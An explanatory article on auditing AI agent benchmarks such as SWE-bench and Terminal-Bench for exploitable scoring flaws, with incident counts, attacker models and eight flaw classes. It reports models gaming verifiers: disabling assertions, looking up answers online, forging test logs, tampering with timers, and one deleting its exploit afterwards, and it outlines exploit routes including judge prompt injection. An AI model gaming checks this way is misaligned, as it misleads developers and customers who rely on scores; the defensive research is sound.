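# Checking AI benchmarks for exploitable design flaws before release

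## How an agent benchmark is scored and where a pre-release audit fits

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do some kind of work, such as repairing software, operating websites or finding security holes. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that acts over many steps to complete a task. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and investors rely on them when choosing between models. A program usually scores the attempts, since nobody could read thousands of them by hand. Sometimes an agent can get full marks without doing the task.

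Since 2025, researchers have tried to find such weaknesses before a benchmark is released. They collect past cases, sort them into flaw classes (recurring kinds of design fault, each defined by its cause) and write questions for designers to work through. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced one such list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, the Agent-Eval Checklist, which is based on eight flaw classes. A pre-release audit is a review of a benchmark's design and code for faults before publication. The faults it can catch depend on how the benchmark turns an attempt at a task into a score.

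### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), perhaps the most cited coding benchmark for agents, contains 2,294 tasks made from real fixes to 12 open-source Python projects. The projects are hosted on GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues selected pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. In each one, the changes to test files became the tests for the task, and the rest became the reference solution, the task's known correct answer.

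One of the tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that one of the library's regression models crashes on true/false input data, although a related model converts such values to numbers. The report's text is the instruction. The environment is the library's code from just before the fix, installed with the other software it needs. The agent gets both, but not the reference solution or the tests. It answers with a patch, a file listing which lines to add and remove.

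The harness is the software that sets up a task, runs the agent on it and collects the result. The verifier is the program, test suite or judging model that decides between pass and fail, and here it consists of ten tests. One of them fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The other nine passed all along and must keep passing, so that a repair cannot break something else. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, scoring runs like this:

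1. The harness restores the project to its state before the repair and installs it.
2. It adds the task's tests and then applies the patch. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic clean-up, scores zero.
3. It runs the tests and saves what they print to a log.
4. A parser extracts a pass or a fail for each test from the log.
5. The task counts as resolved if all ten tests show a pass. A test missing from the log counts as a fail.

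In the published example, Claude 2 wrote a small conversion function. The reference solution was tidier, using an option that the library's input check already had. Both pass because the tests only measure behaviour. Claude 2 received the relevant files as text and wrote its patch in one go, rather than working as an agent. Agents now explore the code and try things out before they submit, but the submission format has stayed the same. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission contains the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch.

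Names for these parts vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for the verifier and "transcript" for the trajectory, the record of everything an agent did and saw during one attempt.

### The trust boundary

The verifier scores the scikit-learn task from a log printed by a container (a sealed-off software environment) that already includes the agent's changes. The log is the weak point in SWE-bench because it is on the agent's side of the trust boundary, the line between what the agent can influence and what the verifier relies on.

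The designers built in a partial defence by having the harness restore the test files to their original state before grading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched past runs for cheating. Its *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* lists five models that edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the benchmark. None of them gained anything from the edits.

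However, the restoration covers only the files in the task's own test changes. Other files that a submission adds stay in place, and the test program automatically loads some kinds of file, including ones that can alter the results it reports. Wang and colleagues used this flaw to build a submission that got almost every task marked as solved without fixing any bugs.

Running the tests in a clean container does not by itself prevent an agent from influencing how it is scored. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes a prepared container for each task, but the harness brings the agent's patch into it, and the patch is enough to carry that influence in. Some benchmarks have even less separation and run the tests in the same environment where the agent worked. Wang and colleagues put Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in that group. A coding benchmark has to run the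 submitted code somewhere, so some contact between that code and the scoring environment is unavoidable, but the designer can choose which of the resulting outputs the verifier accepts as evidence.

The same fault also occurs outside Python test suites. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The checker was trustworthy, but its configuration was part of the package the agent was allowed to deliver, so the agent could reach it without breaking into anything.

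### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by collecting reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes badly specified rewards from reasonable rewards in an environment that leaves a way around the challenge, though it says the border is fuzzy. The distinction still helps designers, because the first problem requires changing the scoring rule and the second requires closing the loophole in the environment.

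CAISI's runs on SWE-bench Verified include examples of what Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call "grader gaming" and "solution contamination". In the example of grader gaming, an assertion (a built-in check in the code) failed under certain conditions, and the issue suggested removing the duplicate entries responsible. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead and passed. In two examples of solution contamination, o3 went online, found a newer version of the library and read how its programmers had fixed the bug. NIST's *Background* to these cases explains that a measurement goes wrong when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This definition suits an audit because a reviewer can examine a benchmark's design without guessing at a model's motives.

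Memorised test data is a different problem, which a better trust boundary would not fix. If a model met a task and its solution during training, it may reproduce the solution without tampering with the verifier or looking anything up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models tested, each from a different company, could reproduce reference solutions or verbatim task details for some tasks.

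Usage of the term "reward hacking" varies. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train another model to improve it, counts data contamination as reward hacking. That fits the definition used here because the agent introduces the contamination during the attempt. For instance, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a dataset whose "train" portion contained the test questions.

Some tasks also contain plain errors. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a change to how a tool reads type hints, but its tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the instruction, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. An agent cannot exploit this error, which makes the score too low. Errors can also make scores too high. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a route-planning task in WebArena, a benchmark of website use, where the judging model accepted "45 + 8 minutes" although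 the right answer was 63 minutes.

All of these are validity defects, meaning faults that make a score misstate ability, but only some are exploitable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* sorts them by two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Reward hacking can exploit a breach of either condition. For example, o3's lookup breaks task validity, and o4-mini's disabled assertion breaks outcome validity.

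In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI found a task whose tests require a parameter that the instruction does not. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so the unfair test ended up measuring memory.

### Three chances to catch a flaw

The first step is a design review, which doesn't require running the benchmark. The reviewer traces where the verdict comes from and asks at each point whether the agent could have altered it. A reviewer who asks this can find the fault in SWE-bench's log. Trust boundaries are also easiest to move at this stage, because no published score depends on the old design yet.

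Test runs before release are the next chance to find flaws. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues ran every candidate task's tests on the unrepaired code and again with the reference solution, and kept a task only if at least one test changed from fail to pass. This validation generally removed about half of the candidates. It also guarantees that a null agent, one that does nothing or returns empty answers, scores zero. Not every benchmark meets that standard. ddkang reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. However, SWE-bench's validation tried only the empty submission and the correct one for each task, so it could not show whether a submission that tampers with the log would pass. Finding that out takes adversarial testing, in which people or models deliberately try to pass tasks without solving them.

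After release, the remaining check is to read trajectories. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it gave them to a panel of language models. As NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each model received the trajectory, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for the rest. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. Reading trajectories can reveal exploits that no designer thought of. Anthropic, for example, observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage in internal tests by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts.

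The drawback of reviewing trajectories is that it can happen only after the agents have run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna coding models were open to some hacking, through leaked version history or solutions on the web. The Laguna developers patched the leaks, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and checked their own runs afterwards, but by then there was already evidence of hacked results on public leaderboards. Wang and colleagues add that automated detectors are unreliable and that every run costs money, and they conclude that the scrutiny should come before the runs. That is a good argument for auditing early, but trajectories are still worth reviewing because it is easier to recognise an exploit in a trajectory than to imagine it from the benchmark's design.

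### Five premises behind the checklists

The checklists are meant to prevent hackable benchmarks, where an agent with only the access it gets in an ordinary test run can earn credit without doing the work. Expecting them to do so depends on five separate premises.

1. Past flaw classes cover future flaws. Wang and colleagues checked that their classes account for every incident in their review, but they had derived the classes from those incidents. Coverage of new cases is a separate matter.
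2. Reviewers answer the items correctly. Three experts reviewed each problem considered for SWE-bench Verified, looking among other things for tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4%. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set even if the rest are flawless. These were mostly unfair tests and not exploits, so the figure is only indirect evidence about security items.
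3. The work is affordable enough that people do it. The two checklists have 43 and 30 items, and each new benchmark, or new version of an old one, needs a fresh pass.
4. The flaws that reviewers find get sound fixes. Wang and colleagues found that patches stopped their original exploits almost everywhere, but that new exploits got past the patches where the agent and the verifier shared an environment.
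5. A benchmark that is sound at release stays sound. Solutions leak onto the web and into training data, and models improve. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving tasks with answers from the internet, and GPT-5 did so more often (three instances against one). Those are tiny numbers, but NIST too expects that cheating may grow with capability.

Losses at these steps compound. In an invented example, the flaw classes cover 90% of future flaws, reviewers detect 70% of those, and 50% of the detected flaws get a repair that lasts (the fourth and fifth premises together). If the steps are independent, the audit prevents 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, or about 32%, of all flaws. Perfect coverage would raise that only to 35%, whereas raising the rate of lasting repair to 90% would raise it to 57%. These figures assume that every designer does the audit. If only half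 do, the 32% falls to 16%.

The result depends a good deal on whether the steps are independent. If the three figures are shares of all flaws and the steps may be related in any way, the result can be anywhere from 10%, when each step misses different flaws, to 50%, when the misses overlap as much as possible.

A benchmark can have several flaws, so an audit that prevents a given share of flaws may fully fix a much smaller share of benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark starts with three flaws, any one of which would let an agent pass every task. With the same invented rates, and again assuming independence, the chance that the audit prevents all three is 0.315 cubed, or about 3%.

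## What it means to call a benchmark hackable

The arithmetic above treats each flaw as either there or not there. But when researchers call a benchmark hackable, they can mean three different things:

- It is open to an informed attacker: someone who reads the benchmark's source code can build an exploit.
- It is open to a blind attacker: an agent that sees only the task, and has instructions to cheat, can find an exploit.
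- Ordinary agents exploit it, without anyone telling them to.

In principle, an informed attacker could build any exploit that a blind attacker finds, and a blind attacker could find any exploit that an ordinary agent stumbles on. The measured rates need not follow this order, because each study has its own models, number of attempts and rules for what counts as an exploit.

### Three results for one benchmark

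Researchers have measured all three on Terminal-Bench, and the results are far apart.

Wang and colleagues had an automated auditor, BenchJack, read the benchmark's source code and build an exploit, which passed nearly all 89 tasks without solving any. The exploit could use only the information and actions that a model has in a normal run, so the source code helped only in planning the attack.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the blind attack in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They told three models to pass each task without doing the work, and did not give them the verifier's code. The models broke 13 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

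In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited trajectories in which ordinary agents passed tasks on version 2.1. They confirmed violations on 10 of the 78 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and on none of the 68 that GPT-6 Astra passed. The other five models had violation rates between 1% and 4.5%.

| Attacker | Terminal-Bench version | Result | Source |
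|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: reads the source | 89 tasks, version not specified | Nearly all 89 tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| Blind: sees the task, told to cheat | 2.0 | 13 of 89 tasks (15%) | Zhong and colleagues |
| Ordinary agent: not told to cheat | 2.1 | From 0 of 68 to 10 of 78 passed tasks (0 to 13%) | Luo and colleagues |

The studies used different denominators. Wang's and Zhong's teams counted all the tasks, while Luo and colleagues counted only tasks that the model and the same company's other models in the comparison had all passed. Over all 89 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 11 with violations, close to the blind attackers' 13. GPT-6 Astra had none in 68 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

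The tasks also differ. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, so some loopholes that the blind attackers used may have been gone before the trajectory audit.

The gap between 13 tasks and nearly 89 arises because BenchJack used a fault that all the tasks share, the lack of separation between agent and tests. An agent has to know about this fault to use it, but can then exploit every task. The blind attackers mostly looked for weaknesses in the task in front of them. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset from the same audit, notes that the exploits they found are specific to each task.

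### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effect of the attacker's knowledge directly by keeping the tasks fixed. Three models attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, given either the task alone, descriptions of eight publicly documented exploit patterns, or the verifier's source code. Each model had three attempts per task under each condition. The table shows the share of tasks each model broke at least once.

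| Attacking model | Task only | Task and known patterns | Task and verifier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 46% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 100% | 100% |

All of these figures are high because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a weaker model had already both solved and hacked. The differences between the columns are more informative. All three models broke almost everything when they had the source, but their results ranged from 37% to 87% when they had only the task, so the result of a blind attack depends as much on the attacker as on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well without the source as with it.

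In the middle column, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 69% to 99% just by reading about tricks that had worked elsewhere, without seeing any of the verifier's code. A benchmark that withstands blind attacks can stop withstanding them once somebody publishes an exploit for a similar one.

Some exploits are hard to find without reading the verifier's source code, even though using them doesn't require it. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics chips, scores a submission by dividing the reference solution's running time by the submission's. The submission ran where it could slow the reference down, which also raises the score. Zhong and colleagues report that none of 49 blind attempts at one KernelBench task found this exploit, while attackers who could read the verifier found it twice.

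### The audit behind Terminal Wrench

The 13 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are a small part of an audit that Bercovich and colleagues started after noticing, while reviewing tasks for one benchmark, that an agent could bypass more than 15% of the verifiers. They collected 1,968 tasks from five sources: 1,376 from SETA (a set of automatically generated tasks), 233 from the original Terminal-Bench, 200 from Terminal-Bench Pro, 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 70 from OpenThoughts-TB-dev.

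The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They first made over 40,000 attempts, using versions of a prompt that told them to look for ways past the verifier, which produced at least one apparent hack on 395 tasks. They then made further attempts on those tasks, and 331 remained after manual spot checks and automated classification. Two months later Zhong and colleagues, the same six researchers, put the number at 323, with 238 from SETA and 85 from the Terminal-Bench family.

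A pass does not prove that a task is hackable, because an agent instructed to cheat may solve the task legitimately instead. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 1,027 of its 2,462 second-stage attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 38 of 2,163. A judging model therefore read each trajectory together with the score and the verifier's output. Under its rubric, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, a genuine solution counts as legitimate even if the prompt asked for a hack. Hacks include copying leaked answers, tampering with protected inputs and submitting superficial work that satisfies only the visible checks.

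The judge labelled 3,632 of the 4,848 passing trajectories (75%) as hacks. The researchers reviewed the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. The true share of false positives would probably be below 6% if those 49 were a random sample, but they were not. The researchers also did not check for hacks that the judge had missed.

The 323 is a broad count because of what the judge included as hacks. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 529, the agent read the verifier's source or an answer key, so some attackers who started out blind did not stay blind. According to the dataset's description, quoted in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the hacks include "non-serious" ones as well as serious exploits.

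Many tasks could be exploited in more than one way. In one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display with three resolutions. The tests relied on the list of installed packages, the running processes and the output of a display tool. The agent controlled all of these, and agents found three independent ways to fake a working display.

### Why a later paper counts 409

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues (the same six researchers and two others) reported the audit again. This time they reported 409 hackable environments out of 1,860 tasks (22%), up from 323 out of 1,968 (16%) in the June paper.

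Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and OpenThoughts-TB-dev shares 20 with the original. Counting each task once gives 1,968 − 88 − 20 = 1,860 tasks. The June figure of 323 already excluded duplicates, so it should be divided by 1,860, which gives about 17%.

The change in the numerator is harder to explain. SETA still has 238 hackable tasks, but the count for the Terminal-Bench family has risen from 85 to 171, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone from 13 of 89 to 47 of 89. The October account of the audit does not explain the increase. Duplicates cannot be the cause, because the April table counts overlapping tasks twice and still has only 107 hackable tasks in the Terminal-Bench family. New attacks also seem unlikely, since both papers report the same 4,848 passes and 3,632 hacks. The new overall total also exceeds the 395 candidates from the first stage. The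 researchers may have changed how they judged trajectories or matched them to tasks, but this is a guess.

Until someone explains the difference, 13 of 89 is best read as a minimum for blind attacks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If 47 is right, blind attackers can break more than half of the benchmark, and the gap between them and the informed attacker is much smaller.

### Cheating rates on cybersecurity tasks

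Estimates of how often ordinary agents cheat can differ by a factor of more than 100 on the same benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates for Cybench. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs. A study using Meerkat, a tool that searches large collections of trajectories, found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes.

The figures differ partly because NIST's is a share of all logs, while the other two are shares of successes. In Kouremetis's runs, agents passed 41.5% of tasks and solved 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The denominator doesn't explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, since both are shares of successes.

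The models also differ between studies. Kouremetis ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty tasks, and all but one cheated. The Meerkat study implicated four models. The two models that NIST caught looking up answers, o3 and GPT-5, are older than most of Kouremetis's 22.

Internet access probably matters most. Kouremetis gave every agent tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and the baseline prompt did not restrict their use. Some of NIST's agents could go online too, but a built-in search tool makes looking up the solution an obvious thing to try. When the prompt listed the forbidden actions and gave automatic failure as the penalty, the share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A clear rule could therefore stop much of the baseline cheating, but eight models still produced cheated passes, and for four models a prompt against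 cheating increased it.

Finally, Kouremetis counts a pass as cheated if the trajectory contains signs of cheating, even if the agent would have passed anyway. The new figure is best described as the rate for newer models with search tools and no rule against using them, which is a realistic set-up. The post calls the figure the "ground truth" behind the earlier estimates, but the earlier studies examined a different set-up.

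### Hard cases

Four kinds of case put the definition of a hackable benchmark (credit without the work, using only ordinary access) under strain.

Some flaws can be exploited only in combination with another flaw. Wang and colleagues give the example of internet access, which may do no harm if nothing useful is online. A benchmark with only that flaw is not hackable under the definition, but it becomes hackable once somebody posts a solution, even if the benchmark itself hasn't changed. A reviewer should therefore record such a flaw and the condition that would make it exploitable, even if no exploit exists yet.

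A lucky pass also earns credit without the ability, but an attacker cannot rely on luck. A reasonable test is whether the trick works again, and Zeng and colleagues instruct their attacking agent to discard any effect it cannot reproduce. Sometimes a design fault lets an agent reproduce a lucky result. In one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, programs fight each other in a simulator that derived its random numbers from the programs' contents. GPT-5.6 Sol made meaningless changes to its program until it got favourable random numbers, then kept that version. Luo and colleagues counted this as a violation, and the benchmark is also hackable here because the agent could generate new numbers as often as it liked.

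Verifiers that accept incomplete work are the most common difficulty. One task in the Terminal Wrench audit asked for a script that monitors the health of disks. An agent's script passed even though it ignored the diagnostic data and judged the disks by file names that revealed the answer. That task is clearly hackable, because its point was to read the data. In Luo's study, an agent wrote all seven requested tests and got credit even though it put them in the wrong file. That verifier was also too lenient, but an attacker would still have to write the tests. A verifier that accepts incomplete work makes a task hackable if the missing part is the ability the task measures.

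As in NIST's account, intent does not matter when deciding whether a benchmark is hackable. It matters more when judging an agent. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if the trajectory shows a concrete mechanism, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. They call other undeserved passes "unearned".

The last case is a published answer that the agent finds by searching. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* treats this as reward hacking and gives the attempt a score of zero. Kouremetis counts searching for a puzzle's solution as hacking, but not searching for general techniques. This is a usable distinction, and it addresses the objection that working programmers look things up all the time. On that view, a benchmark is hackable if the agent can reach the answer to the task it is solving. A designer can choose to allow this, but should say that the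 score then includes skill at finding answers.

### Which attacker a checklist should assume

Writing checklist questions with the informed attacker in mind is practical because this is the only one of the three meanings that a design review can settle directly. The other two require running agents. The answer also lasts longer, since in Zeng's comparison the choice of attacking model made little difference once the attacker had the source. Secrecy is a weak defence for a public benchmark whose agents can use the internet, because an agent may be able to look up the verifier during the run.

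Almost every benchmark fails this test, so failing it does little to show which ones most urgently need repair. BenchJack, for example, got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks it audited. Designers may also spend time on faults that no agent would ever use.

Blind attacks are closer to the conditions of an actual test, where the agent normally has the instruction and the environment but not the verifier's source. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues choose the blind attacker as the threat to defend against. Blind attacks also give the designer a list of broken tasks with a working exploit for each. But a task may survive only because the attacker was weak, and someone has to run the attacks. Filling in a checklist cannot replace running them, though the checklist can include a question about whether the designer did so.

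The argument for looking at ordinary agents is that only the exploits they use distort published scores. However, a designer cannot observe future models before release, and rates of exploitation vary widely between models. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations on 73% of matched passed tasks for one model and on none for another. A low rate is also less reassuring if developers train models on the tasks, because training rewards an exploit each time the agent happens on it.

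The informed attacker seems the right one for a checklist, provided it is kept to the limit Wang and colleagues set. It may read anything while planning but may do only what an agent can do during a run. Without that limit, every benchmark would count as hackable, since a developer who controls the harness can always give the agent the answers. Zhong and colleagues call this "developer-assisted cheating" and note that no change to the verifier can prevent it. Blind attacks can then help designers decide which faults to repair first. They also let designers publish something more precise than "not hackable", such as which models attacked the benchmark, what those models could see, how many attempts they had and how many tasks they passed without doing the work.

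## Flaw classes drawn from past incidents

A checklist needs a list of things that can go wrong, whichever attacker it assumes. Wang and colleagues built their list from published cases of reward hacking, so it depends on which cases became public and how accurately people reported them.

### The incident record

The most quoted figures come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. Because the model was the same, most of this 43-fold difference presumably comes from the tasks and their scoring. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the exploits METR has reported on RE-Bench-style tasks involved visible tests, cached answers and the timer that measured an agent's results. In one run,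 o3 had to speed up a piece of code but instead made the scorer record less time than had passed.

Such rates do not carry over from one benchmark to another. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling them, and asks evaluators to state whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR later found reward hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs on RE-Bench and HCAST combined, or 2.3%. A model with exactly o3's rates on the two benchmarks would also come out at 2.3% if about 5% of the runs were on RE-Bench, so the pooled rate alone does not show that GPT-5 improved on o3.

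The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' version history. If it had failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%. NIST had already mentioned this leak in November 2025, along with a related finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models had used search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

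KernelBench had flaws in how it measured both speed and correctness. As noted earlier, a submission could raise its score by slowing down the reference solution. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the random inputs used to test correctness covered too few cases, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. They also cite earlier work showing that the benchmark left correct answers in GPU memory, where a submission could read them.

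The flaw in τ-bench could inflate scores without a deliberate attack. Some of its airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, and the verifier counted that as success. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

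Some details of these incidents have been misreported. Wang and colleagues write that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hack in more than 30% of METR's runs, but the matching figure is for o3 on RE-Bench, and they omit the low HCAST rate. They also say OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but it mostly found tests that reject correct solutions. Neither error much affects the flaw classes, because deriving a class requires knowing how an exploit worked, not how often it occurred.

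A more serious problem is that the record contains only the exploits somebody noticed. A model that reads the version history leaves an obvious line in its trajectory, but a lucky pass on a lenient test does not. Some models may also hide the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic in which a model deleted its exploit after running it. Flaw classes drawn from the record will therefore tend to reflect the exploits that are easiest to see.

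### From incidents to causes

Wang and colleagues started from the reports on IQuest-Coder and METR's runs, the papers that introduced KernelBench and FrontierCS (a set of open-ended computer science problems), and the paper by Zhu and colleagues. They looked for the security root cause of each incident. They described these causes in terms that fit any benchmark, such as trust, privilege and isolation, and grouped them into eight classes. They then checked by hand that the classes covered every incident. They do not say how many incidents they reviewed or whether two people sorted them independently.

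In the IQuest-Coder case, an agent read the version history. The immediate cause was that the history came with the code. A rule that addresses this cause, such as "delete the history", would only prevent a repeat on similar benchmarks. The root cause was that the agent could reach the reference solution, which also explains the answers that Scale AI's models found online and those in KernelBench's memory. A designer who asks whether the agent can reach the answer by any route may therefore find leaks that have never appeared in an incident report.

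A flaw class can also be too broad. "The score did not reflect the work" covers every incident, so a reviewer can't use it to decide where to look. Choosing a useful level between that and a class that fits only one incident takes judgement.

Investigating one incident can also reveal a different flaw. Wang and colleagues say they based their SWE-bench exploit on the IQuest-Coder report, but their exploit uses the test log rather than the version history. They then found the same lack of separation between agent and verifier in many other benchmarks.

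### The eight flaw classes

The definitions below follow Wang and colleagues, and so do the examples, which describe the benchmarks as they were before any repairs.

1. Isolation failure: the agent and the verifier share an environment, or even a process, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring. SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding skills, runs its tests in the container where the agent has just worked with administrator rights. The tests rely on programs that the agent could have replaced.
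2. Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution, whether in a local file or at a public address. NetArena, a benchmark of network management, keeps 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository.
3. Agent input executed by the evaluator: the verifier runs something the agent wrote as code, with the verifier's own privileges. In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent should submit a list of values. The verifier did not enforce this, and it ran answers of a certain form as code.
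4. Judge prompt injection: the agent's answer goes into a judging model's prompt without protection. WebArena did not mark where the answer began and ended, so the judge could mistake part of the answer for instructions.
5. Weak string matching: the verifier compares texts too loosely. Many WebArena tasks only required the expected words to occur somewhere in the answer, so a single long list of common answers could pass many of them.
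6. Evaluation logic gaps: some path through the scoring code skips a check or gives credit by default. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, an error during scoring produced an empty score, which later steps did not treat as a failure.
7. Trust in untrusted output: the verifier relies on a signal that the agent could have produced. FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, took the final score from a file in a folder that the agent could write to.
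8. Excessive permissions: the agent gets capabilities that the task doesn't need. AgentBench's database tasks ran with administrator rights and a connection to the service that controls every container on the host machine, although they only involve answering questions about a database.

Weak string matching and evaluation logic gaps are faults in the scoring rule. The other six concern the trust boundary.

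The names of the flaw classes can mislead a reviewer who takes them literally. MLE-bench is an example of "answers shipped with the test", although file permissions stopped the agent from reading the answers in the set-up that Wang and colleagues first attacked. The benchmark split public competition data into a training part and a hidden test part the same way every time, so anyone with the original data and the splitting program could reconstruct the hidden labels. A reviewer who searched the agent's folders for an answer file would have missed the flaw.

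The classes also differ in how much damage they do alone. Excessive permissions, like the internet access discussed earlier, rarely break a benchmark without another flaw, but they can make other flaws more harmful. In AgentBench, running the agent's answer as code was enough to falsify scores, and the unneeded permissions meant the same flaw could also give control of the host machine.

### Where the classes overlap

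Wang and colleagues classify the flaw in SWE-bench Verified in three different ways. They use it as the example of isolation failure in the appendix that illustrates the classes, list it under trust in untrusted output in their main table of audited benchmarks, and name both untrusted output and evaluation logic gaps in their detailed description of the exploit.

Each label describes a real part of the problem. The submission's files and the tests run in one process, which is an isolation failure. The verifier bases its verdict on a log printed in that process, which is misplaced trust. The program that reads the log accepts forged lines, which is a logic gap. All three are part of the same causal chain, and someone could try to break it at any of them.

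SWE-bench Verified is one of seven audited benchmarks, out of ten, for which the main table and the detailed descriptions disagree on the main flaw classes. They agree only for AgentBench, NetArena and FrontierSWE. This is partly because the table has room for one or two major flaws, while the descriptions list everything an exploit used. But that doesn't explain the difference for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. The table lists its flaw as trust in untrusted output, while the description begins with the verifier running text from the agent's machine as code.

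This overlap adds some repeated work but otherwise does little harm in a checklist meant to find flaws. It may help, because a reviewer who misses a fault under one heading can catch it under another. If a reviewer had a 70% chance of noticing a fault under each of two headings, and the chances were independent, the reviewer would catch it 91% of the time. The chances won't be fully independent, since a reviewer who misunderstands the architecture will probably miss the fault twice, but the second heading cannot lower the chance of catching it.

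Overlap between flaw classes affects both counts and repairs. Which class appears more common depends on where the reviewer filed the borderline cases, so two audits of the same benchmark can report different totals for the same flaws. Someone who files the SWE-bench flaw under logic gaps may write a stricter log parser, but the agent's code would still run in the process that produces the log. A sensible practice is to record each flaw once, by the path from the agent to the score, and attach every class label that fits.

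*BenchShield* takes roughly this approach, classifying each link in an exploit rather than the exploit as a whole. Of 110 exploits that began with one kind of link and ended with another, 106 crossed between what it calls vector classes, so they don't fit neatly into any single class. Commonly, the agent first gained control of something the verifier trusted and then used it to supply the score.

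### Two other ways to divide faults

The eight classes cover ways to exploit a benchmark. Other researchers have classified the wider set of validity defects, and a reviewer using their schemes would look for problems in different places.

Zhu and colleagues start from what a score should mean. A pass is informative if two equivalences hold:

ability ⇔ success ⇔ pass

The left-hand equivalence is task validity and the right-hand one is outcome validity. Each can fail in either direction, so there are four kinds of fault.

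| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | Success without the ability: KernelBench left correct answers in memory | Ability without success: limits on requests to WebArena's websites stopped agents from finishing |
| Outcome validity fails | A pass without success: SWE-bench Verified's tests miss some incorrect repairs | Success without a pass: a checker rejects a correct answer because of its format |

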